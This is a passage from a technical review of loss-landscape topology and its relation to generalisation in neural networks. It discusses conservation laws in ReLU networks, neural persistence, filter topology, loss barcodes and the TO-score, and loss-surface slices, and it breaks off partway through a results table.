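They then tested the effect on a standard dataset for classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant. The networks had 2 to 9 hidden neurons. For each size, the researchers varied the number of neurons with positive c from none to all and trained from 100 random initialisations per setting, for 5,200 runs in all. Average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive c rose, and it depended on that number rather than on their share of the hidden layer.

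Like the networks stuck in Safran and Shamir's bad minima, the trapped two-neuron network predicts badly because it can't fit the target at all. Its error is about 7/6 on both training data and new data, so its higher test loss does not show a larger generalisation gap.

The same confinement could in principle separate good solutions from bad ones that fit equally well. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron with negative c, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 0. If the true function is max(0, x₂), the component with positive v contains an exact solution, while the best network in the other component outputs zero everywhere. Both fit the training example. As in the two-weight model, the training example doesn't determine which component is better, because the example would be the same if the true function were −max(0, x₂), and then the component with negative v would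 be better.

### Deeper networks and ordinary training

Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, extended the 2024 theorem from one hidden layer to any feedforward wiring. They proved that the set is connected unless the network has bottleneck neurons, which are hidden neurons with only one incoming or only one outgoing connection. In a fully connected network with several neurons in every hidden layer, these occur only next to a single input or a single output. For example, if the network has one output, every neuron in the last hidden layer is a bottleneck, and a negative c there again fixes the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight.

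Their experiments measured training loss, so they show the failure to fit directly. They trained a 10-layer network with half a million weights to add two numbers, and smaller networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5 and photographs as cats or dogs. In each task, they compared starting points that differed only in the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer. Training loss stalled when the neurons in that layer had negative c and signs that ruled out a solution, while the other starting points allowed a good fit.

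With ten outputs there is no such bottleneck, because one of a neuron's outgoing weights can pass through zero while the others grow to keep the sum of their squares large enough. The set is in one piece, though it can still have higher-dimensional holes. Both fully connected networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had ten outputs, so this obstruction can't explain why they generalised when trained on real labels but not on random ones.

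Even with one output, common ways of initialising the weights make the problem unlikely in most wide networks. Under Kaiming initialisation, a standard method for ReLU networks, each incoming weight of a neuron with d inputs has variance 2/d, and each outgoing weight has variance 2/m, where m is the number of hidden neurons. The squared length of a neuron's incoming weight vector therefore averages 2, while its squared outgoing weight averages 2/m. With 30 inputs, the formula of Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino gives a chance of at least one neuron having negative c of about 31% for 2 hidden neurons, 5% for 9 and 0.2% for 20.

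With two inputs, the chance instead rises with width, from 50% for 2 neurons to about 63% for 100. But a disconnected set isn't necessarily an obstacle, because on average only about one of those 100 neurons has negative c, and the rest can change sign.

Rescaling a neuron's weights can also remove the obstruction without changing the starting function. If a neuron has incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, then c = −3. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one gives c = +3. The network's predictions and loss stay the same, but the outgoing weight can now change sign. The same function can therefore give different numbers of components, depending on which starting weights represent it.

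The conservation law also requires gradient flow. After one gradient descent step with learning rate η, c has changed by

η² (|∂L/∂u|² − (∂L/∂v)²)

For the network that predicts u·v·x with loss (uv − 6)², each gradient descent step multiplies c by 1 − 4η²(uv − 6)². With small enough steps, the two weights become more equal in size. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this as a systematic drift towards flatter solutions. In deep linear networks with several parallel pathways, gradient flow tends to concentrate the signal in one pathway, and *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that a high learning rate can redistribute it. A finite step can also change the sign of an outgoing weight without the weight ever being zero.

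SGD adds random noise. According to *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), this noise moves quantities like c towards an equilibrium that depends on the noise and the penalty on large weights. The conservation law also does not hold for Adam, a widely used optimiser that combines current and past gradients.

A penalty on squared weights also breaks the conservation law, but by itself it does not let v change sign when c is negative. If the penalty adds (λ/2)(|u|² + v²) to the loss, gradient flow gives dc/dt = −2λc, so c shrinks exponentially towards zero. A negative c therefore stays negative at every finite time, so v still can't pass through zero.

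Multi-head attention, the main component of Transformers, also has conserved quantities, and Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) derived a complete set of them in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*. They also showed that a continuous symmetry does not always produce a conserved quantity. For example, a linear network made of two 2 by 2 matrices has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. A conserved quantity also does not always split weight space, as the neurons with positive c show.

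Gradient flow can miss the global minimum even when a network has infinitely many hidden neurons. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) showed this with a dataset of three examples in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*. They attributed the failure to early alignment, in which neurons that start with small weights turn towards a few directions near the beginning of training. Poor training alone is therefore not evidence of a topological obstruction.

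### Neural persistence

Other researchers have studied the topology of a network's trained weights. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure that treats each layer as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as connection strengths. The measure uses no data or loss values, so it does not describe the loss landscape.

To calculate it:

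1. Divide every absolute weight by the largest one in the network, so that all connection strengths lie between 0 and 1.
2. Start with the neurons on both sides of a layer and no connections. Lower a threshold from 1 to 0, adding each connection when the threshold reaches its strength.
3. Whenever a connection joins two separate pieces, record its strength w. A layer with n neurons on its two sides gives n − 1 such values.
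4. Combine the values as NP = (Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p), usually with p = 2.

Some versions add 1 to the sum for the last piece, which never merges with another. Dividing by (n − 1)^(1/p) puts layers of different sizes on the same scale, and averaging over layers gives a value for the network. The recorded connections form the maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of connections that links all the neurons without a loop.

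Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, with four connections of strength 1 and two of strength 0.2. If both weak connections belong to the third output, the other four neurons join at threshold 1 and the third output joins at 0.2. The recorded values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, so NP = 0.8. Swapping one of the third output's weak connections with a strong one from another output keeps the same six strengths, but all the neurons now join at threshold 1 and NP falls to 0.

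Rieck and colleagues found that neural persistence was higher in networks trained on MNIST with dropout or batch normalisation, two common training aids. Dropout had the larger effect, and test accuracy showed the same trend. They also tried stopping training once neural persistence had not risen for a set time, instead of using the loss on held-out validation data, as is usual. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, their rule stopped training about half an epoch (half a pass through the training data) earlier on average, and accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower. The rule's practical advantage is that it needs no validation data.

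However, they found no correlation between neural persistence and validation accuracy in deeper networks. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons on Fashion-MNIST, starting some from weights chosen to give high neural persistence. Among the networks that finished with neural persistence between 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy ranged from 9.8%, about the level of guessing, to 86.3%. The stopping rule can still work because it depends on when neural persistence stops rising, not on how high it is. The rule did worse on convolutional layers, where stopping early lowered accuracy by up to 4%.

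Neural persistence can't determine test error, because networks that make the same predictions can have different values of it. For example, a network with two inputs, one hidden ReLU neuron and one output has an average normalised neural persistence of about 0.18 if the neuron's incoming weights are 1 and 0.5 and its outgoing weight is 1. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one raises this to about 0.55 without changing any prediction.

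### How much of neural persistence is topology?

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) proved bounds on neural persistence that depend mostly on the largest weight attached to each neuron. They inferred from these bounds that the two main influences on neural persistence are the variance of the weights and whether the large weights are concentrated on a few neurons.

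To separate the two, they shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks, which preserves the variance but destroys any pattern in where the large weights are. Shuffling substantially changed neural persistence in linear classifiers, which have a single layer and whose large weights correspond to informative pixels. Among linear classifiers trained on the same dataset, though, variance alone accounted for about 99% of the differences in neural persistence.

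Deep networks gave a different result. Girrbach and colleagues trained 1,440 of them on three image datasets, with two to four layers of weights and hidden layers of 50 to 650 neurons. Shuffling a layer's weights usually changed neural persistence in the first layer, but in later layers the change was mostly less than 0.02, no more than the variation between training runs. Statistical tests detected an effect in 60 of 72 cases for the first layer and in none of 144 cases for later layers. Shuffling a layer's weights would normally ruin a network's predictions, yet it barely changes neural persistence in later layers, so neural persistence can't reflect what those layers have learned.

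They then replaced neural persistence with the variance of the weights in the stopping rule. Training lasted two epochs longer on average, with a small increase in test accuracy. Variance was also about as good as neural persistence at distinguishing networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation. In the 2018 paper, Rieck and colleagues had tried the overall size of the weights as a simpler substitute, but that rule never triggered, which they took as a sign that neural persistence captures something extra. The later results counter that argument by showing that variance, another simple measure, is a good substitute.

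Girrbach and colleagues also proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which standardises the weights in each layer and follows the strongest paths from inputs to outputs. It no longer tracked the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. They concluded that it remains difficult to judge generalisation, or even whether training has converged, from the weights alone. A version that also used the network's responses to data was useful for a different task, detecting corrupted images.

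### The shape of learned filters

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, treated each 3 by 3 filter as a point in nine dimensions and studied the shape the points form. They trained 100 networks on MNIST, which gave 6,400 first-layer filters. After subtracting each filter's average and scaling the filters to the same length, they kept the 1,920 points in the densest regions.

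The points lay close to a circle. Each point is a filter that detects an edge at a particular angle, and turning the edge through 360 degrees leads back to the starting filter. Persistent homology, which connects points at ever larger distances and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in, confirmed the shape, since one loop lasted much longer than the rest. The same circle was the dominant shape in layers 2 to 12 of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Earlier work had found this circle in small patches of natural photographs, so the filters seem to reflect regularities in images.

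Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson went on to claim that a simple topological structure indicates good generalisation. In their most direct test, they trained networks on MNIST to about 99% accuracy and then tested them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Averaged over three runs, networks whose first layer they had fixed to an ideal circle of edge filters got 28% right, compared with 12% for networks with a first layer fixed to random filters and 11% for networks trained normally.

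This intervention improved performance on a new kind of image, but it changed what the filters detect as well as the shape they form. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that edges are useful for recognising both handwritten digits and house numbers. Rearranging the nine positions in every filter in the same way would preserve all the distances between filters, and therefore the circle and the lifetime of its loop, but most of the filters would no longer detect edges. Comparing the original filters with the rearranged ones would test whether the topology helps, which a comparison with random filters does not.

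The other evidence is correlational. The loop in the filters lasted longer in networks trained on SVHN than in those trained on MNIST (1.27 compared with 1.10), and the SVHN networks transferred better, getting 54% of MNIST digits right. However, SVHN is the more varied dataset, which could explain both differences. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also plotted the loop's lifetime and test accuracy during training and reported a connection. Training time is a confounder, because any structure that develops as a network learns will tend to correlate with accuracy.

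Some of their results count against using the circle as an indicator. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the first-layer filters formed a circle after 400 training steps, but it had broken apart by step 500. At the end of training, when the networks reached about 77% test accuracy, these filters formed five clusters and no significant circle. (A circle did appear in the second layer.)

*Topological Deep Learning* (2021) built on this work with layers whose filters lie on a circle or on a Klein bottle, a closed surface that describes common patches in photographs. Networks with these layers generalised better in its experiments. The filters stayed fixed during training to prevent overfitting, and the paper conjectures that this contributed to the improvement. Fixing filters leaves fewer weights to adapt to the training examples, whatever shape the filters form.

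Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, applied a similar method to whole neurons, treating each neuron's list of incoming weights as a point. Gogulapati trained a network with five hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST with correct labels, with one fixed random assignment of labels, and with a new random assignment every epoch, using the same five initialisations each time. The networks with correct labels reached 89.4% test accuracy. Those with fixed random labels fitted 67.9% of their training labels and reached 10.3% test accuracy.

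In the third hidden layer, the total lifetime of the loops was longer with correct labels than with fixed random labels for all five initialisations. But with only five pairs, the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.4375. The networks also differed in how well they had fitted their training labels, so the difference in loop lifetimes could reflect that instead of generalisation.

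Gogulapati also tested whether measurements from the first five epochs could identify which kind of labels a network was learning. Random guessing would classify 5 of the 15 networks correctly on average. Topological measurements classified 9 correctly, ordinary measurements such as the loss and the size of the weights classified 10, and the two together classified 9.

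## Do barriers between minima predict test error?

The length of a minimum's bar in the loss barcode could distinguish solutions that generalise from solutions that don't, which a property of the whole landscape can't do. Barannikov and colleagues first published *Loss Barcode* in 2020 under the title *Topological obstructions in neural networks learning*. The 2020 abstract reported "an intriguing connection" between bar length and generalisation error, but the March 2026 abstract reports a connection only "in certain situations". The main evidence for the connection is an experiment with two learning-rate schedules.

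### How to compute a bar

For a minimum p of the training loss L, the escape height is

h(p) = min over γ of [ max over t of L(γ(t)) ]

where γ ranges over all paths that start at p and end at a point with a loss below L(p). The bar of p is [L(p), h(p)).

Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, showed why h(p) is the level at which the piece of the sublevel set around p merges with a piece containing a lower minimum. If they merge at level c, some path joins p to the lower minimum without the loss exceeding c. Below c the pieces are separate, so every path from p to that minimum has to rise to at least c. The pass where the pieces merge need not be the one nearest to p, because the nearest pass may lead only to a higher minimum.

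For very small networks, the 2019 algorithm estimates all the bars of minima within a chosen box in weight space:

1. Sample many weight settings from the box, calculate the loss at each, and connect settings that are close together.
2. Add the settings one at a time, in order of increasing loss.
3. If a new setting has no neighbours among those already added, it is a minimum and starts a bar.
4. If its neighbours belong to two or more separate pieces, it is a pass. The pieces merge, and all their bars end except the one that started lowest.

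If every point in the box is within ε of a sample, and the loss changes by at most C per unit of distance, the error in the bars is less than Cε. With D weights and N samples, the typical distance to the nearest sample shrinks like N^(−1/D), so halving it takes 2^D times as many samples. Barannikov and colleagues tested at most 15 weights, for which halving the distance takes 32,768 times as many samples.

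This is impossible for a network with a million weights, so *Topological obstructions in neural networks learning* uses the min-max formula instead:

1. Train several networks with the same architecture.
2. For each pair, optimise a path with one bend, much as Garipov and colleagues did.
3. Record the highest loss on each path.
4. For each network, find the path to a network of lower loss with the lowest peak. Subtract the network's own loss from that peak to estimate its barrier.

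Suppose networks A, B and C have training losses of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The path between A and B peaks at 0.010, the one between A and C at 0.020, and the one between B and C at 0.006. Of C's paths to networks with lower loss, the one to B has the lower peak, so C's estimated bar is [0.003, 0.006). Only A has a lower loss than B, so B's bar is [0.002, 0.010). A has the lowest loss of the three, so its bar has no end.

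The topological obstructions score, or TO-score, is the length of the longest finite bar divided by √2. Here it is 0.008/√2, or about 0.0057. Dividing by √2 gives the bar's distance from the diagonal when each bar is plotted as a point with its start and end as coordinates. Bars of zero length would lie on the diagonal.

### Why the estimates are too high

Like the path searches described earlier, this one gives only an upper estimate of the barrier. It covers only one-bend paths to a few destinations, whereas the formula allows every path to every point of lower loss.

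Some of the missing destinations are easy to construct. The definition requires only that the destination have a lower loss than B, so a path from B to a copy of A with its hidden neurons reordered counts just as a path to A does. One can therefore align the networks before searching for paths. Keeping the lower of the barriers found with and without alignment can lower the estimate but never raise it.

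If a network's loss falls when training continues, straight segments joining its successive weight settings also form a path to lower loss. The highest loss along that path is another upper limit on the escape height. If the loss never rises along the path, the barrier is zero, so the network had not reached a true minimum.

Comparisons between networks are uncertain because the search can overestimate their barriers. For example, estimates of 0.010 and 0.006 could come from true barriers of 0.004 and 0.005, and then the network with the higher estimate would have the lower barrier. The comparison is informative only if the search overestimates both barriers to a similar degree.

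### What a score of zero means

The bars of minima have index 0, and bars of higher index track the higher Betti numbers in the same way. Barannikov and colleagues proved that if the TO-score is zero in every index, some change of coordinates on weight space makes the loss convex.

The simplest case is a smooth loss that has bounded sublevel sets and curves up or down in every direction at each flat point. Each flat point then starts or ends exactly one bar. Weight space is in one piece and has no holes, so only the global minimum's bar never ends. If there are no finite bars, the global minimum is the only flat point. Every line of steepest descent then leads to it, and a change of coordinates can turn the surface into a bowl.

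The condition on every index is necessary. For two weights, the loss (w₁² + w₂² − 1)² is zero on a circle and has a peak of height 1 at the centre. All its non-empty sublevel sets are connected, so index 0 has no finite bars. But the sublevel sets below level 1 have a hole around the peak, which gives a bar [0, 1) in index 1. A convex function's sublevel sets have no holes. Experiments that measure only the bars of minima can't detect such a hole, so they can't confirm that the theorem applies to a real network.

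This loss also shows that training can succeed without a zero score. Gradient flow reaches the circle from every starting point except the exact centre.

The theorem concerns the training loss, and even a convex training loss does not guarantee good generalisation. The earlier two-weight model with loss (w₁ − 1)² is already convex, so its score is zero in every index, yet its solutions have test losses from 0 upwards without limit. In contrast, the pass at height 36 between the two branches of uv = 6 gives one of them the bar [0, 36), for a score of about 25.5, although both branches make the same predictions. (The branches are equally low, so which of them gets the finite bar is arbitrary.)

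### Depth, width and skip connections

One of the two main observations in *Topological obstructions in neural networks learning* is that the bars and the TO-score decrease as networks get deeper and wider. The experiments used fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-like networks with skip connections on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The 2019 experiments on tiny networks found a similar pattern with depth. Each network had to reproduce a sum of sine and cosine waves at 101 evenly spaced inputs, with a penalty on large weights.

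| Hidden layers | Upper ends of the bars |
|---|---|
| One layer of 2 neurons | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Two layers of 2 neurons | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Three layers of 2 neurons | 0.1 to 0.3 |

These numbers are the heights at which the bars end, not their lengths. A deeper network has more weights and can fit the waves more closely, which lowers its minima, so the bars can move down without getting shorter.

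Barannikov and colleagues also observed that the bars occupy a tiny part of the loss's range, since the loss reached 200 or more elsewhere in the box. That comparison depends on the size of the box, because the penalty alone grows without limit as the weights grow. A larger box would make the same bars look smaller.

They concluded that gradient descent can't get stuck at high local minima, which is reasonable for these networks. They also argued that if all the bars are low, a low-loss path joins any two minima, so the predictions at the two minima must be "somehow equivalent". This does not follow, since Lubana and colleagues found low-loss curves between networks that relied on different features.

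Wider networks have shorter bars, which is consistent with the theorems on connected sublevel sets and with the small barriers that Draxler and colleagues found between large networks. This is evidence that increasing a network's size makes its training loss easier to minimise. But size also changes capacity, so these results don't show that shorter bars improve generalisation.

Skip connections allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because one can often add them without adding weights. But they change the function that each weight setting computes, and so change both the training loss and the test loss. The new architecture could therefore cause both a change in the bars and a change in test error.

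### Two learning rates

To study generalisation directly, Barannikov and colleagues trained two groups of small ResNets with the same architecture and data but different learning rates. One group had a small constant learning rate, and the other had an annealed rate, which starts high and falls during training.

| Data | Learning rate | Epochs | Average test accuracy | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
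| CIFAR-10 | Small, constant | 4,500 | 72.66% | Higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Annealed | 300 | 80.64% | Lower |
| SVHN | Small, constant | 1,500 | 89.99% | Higher |
| SVHN | Annealed | 100 | 94.22% | Lower |

(One of the paper's own tables has 80.83% for the annealed CIFAR-10 networks.)

The differences in accuracy are large, about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on SVHN. On both datasets, the group with higher bars generalised worse, as one would expect if long bars indicated poor solutions.

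However, the learning rate differs between the groups, and it may affect bar length and test accuracy separately. The results in the paper and its appendices are averages for each group. They don't include a correlation between bar length and test error among networks trained in the same way, so it is unclear whether bar length helps predict test error once the learning rate is known.

With only two groups per dataset, almost anything that differs between them will appear to predict test error. The number of epochs, for example, appears to predict it just as the bars do. The groups that trained 15 times longer had lower accuracy on both datasets, but this doesn't show that the extra epochs caused the difference.

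Training loss also differed, averaging 0.0061 on SVHN with the small constant rate and 0.0034 with the annealed rate. A bar that starts higher can also end higher without being longer. Barannikov and colleagues claimed in 2019 that lower bars go with better generalisation among groups of minima with the same loss. They mentioned supporting experiments but gave no data, and the SVHN comparison doesn't meet the condition of equal loss.

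The path search may also have affected the two groups differently. Barannikov and colleagues used the annealed procedure to optimise every path, including those between networks trained with a small constant learning rate, so the network at the bend of such a path was trained differently from the two at its ends. If annealing moves the bend into a region typical of annealed solutions, the straight segments leading to it may cross higher loss than a better path would. Part of the height of the worse group's bars would then come from the search. Using both procedures on both groups, and allowing more bends, would show how much this matters.

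### How a learning rate can change accuracy without barriers

The learning rate was already known to affect accuracy, and there is an explanation for this that doesn't involve barriers. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) attributes the effect to the order in which a network learns different patterns.

In one example, two Wide ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10, one with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.01. The network that started at 0.01 had higher training and validation accuracy until epoch 60, when both rates were lowered. The other network then overtook it on validation accuracy.

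Their theory concerns a two-layer network and data with two kinds of pattern. Some patterns are simple enough for a linear classifier to fit, but they are noisy, so learning them well takes many examples. Others have almost no noise but need a more complex classifier, which a neural network can learn from few examples. Of the training examples, 20% contain only a simple pattern, 20% only a complex one, and 60% both.

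With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns the complex patterns. It can then classify the mixed examples without using their simple patterns, so it learns the simple patterns from only the 20% of examples that contain no complex ones. With a large learning rate, noise in the updates initially prevents the network from learning the complex patterns. It therefore learns the simple patterns from 80% of the examples, and learns the complex ones after the rate falls. Li and colleagues proved that the network trained with the large initial rate generalises better in this setting.

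They tested the idea by adding a patch of 7 by 7 pixels to CIFAR-10 images. About 64% of the training images contained both a normal picture and a patch, 16% only a patch, and 20% only a picture. The patches were easy to memorise. A network with a small learning rate learned them very early and then reached about 70% accuracy on pictures without patches, compared with about 83% when it trained on the full, unaltered dataset. A network with a large initial rate did not learn the patches until the rate fell.

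In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the small learning rate but added random noise inside the network during training, reducing the noise over time. Validation accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose by 4.72%. So adding noise can recover part of the accuracy lost by using a small learning rate, as the theory predicts.

These results don't rule out a role for barriers, since the order of learning could also determine which minimum a network reaches and how long its bar is. To separate the explanations, one could add the same noise to the small-rate networks in the barcode experiment and measure the bars again. If accuracy rose and the bars stayed the same, the bars would not explain that gain. If the bars shortened too, one would still have to check that the noise had not changed accuracy and bar length independently.

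A simpler test is to train networks with the same learning rate and different random seeds, then compare each network's bar with its test error. This would take many networks, because the differences in test error would probably be small. Repeating the test at several learning rates would show whether the relationship holds among networks trained at the same rate or only across different rates.

Higher barriers may not predict higher test error in general, since Yu and Morozov found higher barriers between L-BFGS solutions than between SGD solutions even when their test losses were similar. The narrower wording of the 2026 abstract is more accurate than the original. The learning-rate experiment supports a connection between barriers and test error when comparing two groups of small image classifiers on two datasets, but it doesn't show whether the connection exists among networks that share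 a training method.

### Barcodes for a small GPT

Barannikov and colleagues also applied their method to a GPT with 10 million parameters, a Transformer that learns to predict the next piece of a text. They trained it from four random seeds, considered minima at two levels of training loss, and found no low-loss path between the minima.

So paths with one bend, which often work for image classifiers, were not enough here. A low-loss path with a more complicated shape may still exist, as with the Transformers that Yang and colleagues trained to translate.

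The experiment also did not align the networks first, which is a serious limitation for Transformers because they have many symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list several ways, besides reordering neurons, to change a Transformer's weights without changing its function:

- Reorder the attention heads, the parallel units that combine information from different positions in the text.
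- Rotate the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate.
- Apply an invertible matrix inside an attention head and cancel it with the inverse.

Earlier methods that only reordered neurons often left a barrier between Transformers. Theus and colleagues also used the other symmetries, and one version of their method trained the alignment to reduce the loss along the path. They found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained Vision Transformers, which process images. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that accounting for symmetries often reveals such paths.

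These straight paths end at an aligned copy of the other network, which the loss barcode treats as an equally valid destination. If network A has a lower loss than network B, a low-loss path from B to an aligned copy of A means that B's bar is short.

Theus and colleagues studied different models, so their paths don't prove that the bars of the 10-million-parameter GPT are short. But they show that a failed search between unaligned Transformers is weak evidence of a barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) similarly notes that a continuous low-loss path between distant, unaligned networks is hard to find, and that alignment can make the search easier.

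The GPT experiment also cannot establish a link with generalisation. Four seeds are too few for a reliable correlation between bar length and test loss, and the networks have two different levels of training loss. A more informative experiment would align many GPTs with the same training loss, estimate their bars again, and test whether those with longer bars predict new text worse.

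## What do low-dimensional slices of the landscape show?

A path search measures the loss along only a few lines. To see more of the surface around a trained network, researchers compute the loss on a flat slice through weight space, usually with two dimensions and at most about five. They can work out the topology of such a slice directly, which is impossible for the whole landscape of a large network. Several papers link the slice's topology to generalisation.

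### How to make a slice and its merge tree

Let w* be the trained weights and δ₁, …, δₙ the chosen directions. The slice is the function

f(α₁, …, αₙ) = L(w* + α₁δ₁ + … + αₙδₙ)

computed on a grid of values of the α's. The trained network is at the centre, where every α is zero. There are three common ways to choose the directions:

- Random: draw every component from a normal distribution.
- Filter-normalised: draw a random direction, then rescale the part that belongs to each filter, or to each neuron's incoming weights, to the length those weights have in the trained network.
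- Top Hessian eigenvectors: use the directions in which the loss curves most at w*.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, introduced filter normalisation because rescaling a network's weights can change how sharp its minimum looks. In a network that predicts u·v·x, the weights (u, v) = (2, 3) and (0.02, 300) compute the same function. Adding 1 to u changes uv from 6 to 9 in the first case and to 306 in the second, so the second minimum looks far sharper. If the steps are proportional to each weight, increasing u by half gives uv = 9 in both cases, and the two slices are identical.

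They saw this effect in a nine-layer VGG trained with small batches of 128 images or large batches of 8,192. Along the straight line between the two solutions, the large-batch solution looked sharper without weight decay and flatter with it, although the small-batch solution generalised better in both cases. In filter-normalised slices, the large-batch solution looked somewhat sharper both with and without weight decay.

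Researchers compute the topology of a slice with the method described earlier for very small networks, which adds points in order of increasing loss. The result is a merge tree, in which each minimum is the tip of a branch and two branches join at the height of the pass where their pieces meet. For the one-weight landscape, the tree has tips at heights 0 and 1 that join at height 3. A merge tree contains the same information as the bars and also records which pieces merge with which. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (2024) draws the tree as a row of valleys, so that slices with more than two dimensions can be shown on a page. Merge trees are still unusual in machine learning, according to *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026).

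Grids quickly become expensive. With 51 points per direction, a slice needs 2,601 loss calculations in two dimensions and about 345 million in five.

### Why a slice can have a different topology

The loss (w₁² + w₂² − 1)² is zero on a circle. At the point (1, 0), its curvature is 8 in the w₁ direction and 0 in the w₂ direction, so the top Hessian eigenvector points along w₁. The slice in that direction is (w₁² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1 with a barrier of height 1 between them. The full landscape has no barrier between them, because the circle connects them at zero loss.

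A slice can also hide a real barrier. The loss (w₁² − 1)² + 10w₂² has two minima, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and it reaches at least 1 on every path between them. At (1, 0), the curvature is 8 along w₁ and 20 along w₂, so the top eigenvector points along w₂. The slice through (1, 0) in that direction is the single bowl 10w₂², which includes neither the barrier nor the other minimum.

Any path within a slice is also a path through the full weight space, with the same loss at each point, so two points connected in a sublevel set of the slice are also connected in the full sublevel set. But two points that are separate in the slice may be connected by a path outside it. A slice therefore gives only an upper limit on a barrier, as a path search does. Top Hessian eigenvectors are a poor choice of slice directions for finding connections in over-parameterised networks, because by Cooper's theorem the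 zero-loss set runs along the directions with no curvature.

Chen and colleagues found apparent barriers of this kind in graph neural networks, which process molecules as atoms joined by bonds. Some basins were separate in a three-dimensional slice but part of a single valley in a five-dimensional one. They concluded that the barriers in three dimensions were artefacts, which is correct if the grid was fine enough. Their method counts neighbouring grid points as connected even if a narrow ridge separates them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grids with more dimensions have to be sparser. The barriers that remain in five dimensions could also be artefacts, since a sixth direction might remove them.

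Random directions can also hide saddle points, as Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) showed in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so positive ones can outweigh negative ones. They took 10,000 random two-dimensional slices through a toy saddle point with 1,000 directions of upward curvature and somewhat fewer of downward curvature, and only about 0.5% of the slices looked like a saddle.

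The same happened with a ResNet-56 and a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10. In random slices, both appeared to be at a minimum, but each had at least one direction of downward curvature. Following that direction from the DenseNet led to a point, not visible in the random slice, where the training loss was more than ten times lower but the test loss was large. Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in a random slice as a measure of generalisation error. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) rightly presents its slices only as qualitative local views.

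*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) says that random slices have low sensitivity but high specificity, meaning that they miss many difficulties but don't show any that aren't there. The specificity claim holds for non-convexity, since a hump in the slice is also a hump in the full landscape, but a slice can show separate basins that are connected in the full landscape. For example, a line through the middle of a circle of minima crosses it at two points, which look like separate basins in the slice.

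A slice can have almost any topology if researchers can choose its directions freely. In *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) took simple pictures of about 50 by 50 pixels and searched for a plane in weight space where the loss was low at the black pixels and high at the white ones. With a small convolutional network, they found a matching plane for every picture of reasonable size that they tried. On Fashion-MNIST, the picture looked almost the same in the test loss as in the training loss.

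Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, proved that for any dataset, the loss surface of a large enough network contains any smooth low-dimensional pattern. Their construction sets the first layer's weights to zero, so the output depends on the first layer's biases and not on the input. Two of these biases are the coordinates of the slice, and the later layers turn them into the chosen pattern. The labels affect the pattern only through how often each one occurs, so shuffling them among the images doesn't change it. In a second construction, the pattern also contains a point close to the global minimum.

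A large enough leaky ReLU network can meet the conditions of both this theorem and Nguyen's. All its sublevel sets are then connected, but its loss landscape has slices with as many separate basins as one likes. Researchers who choose directions by a fixed rule are unlikely to find such slices, but the number of basins they count still depends on the rule.

### Sampling by retraining

Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, tried to sample the regions that training actually visits. Their "jump and retrain" method has four steps:

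1. Start from a trained network and move its weights a set distance in a random, filter-normalised direction.
2. Retrain it for 40 or 50 epochs with the original optimiser.
3. Record the weights and the loss at each epoch.
4. Repeat with other directions and distances.

They trained 108 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different depths, widths, batch sizes and levels of weight decay, and with or without data augmentation. Test accuracy ranged from about 85% to 95%. They divided the networks into five nearly equal classes by test loss, then trained 11 simple classifiers to predict a network's class from the training losses and accuracies at 640 sampled points. They also tried to predict which of three levels of weight decay each network had used, and whether it had used augmentation. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy.

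| Sampling method | Test-loss class | Weight decay | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
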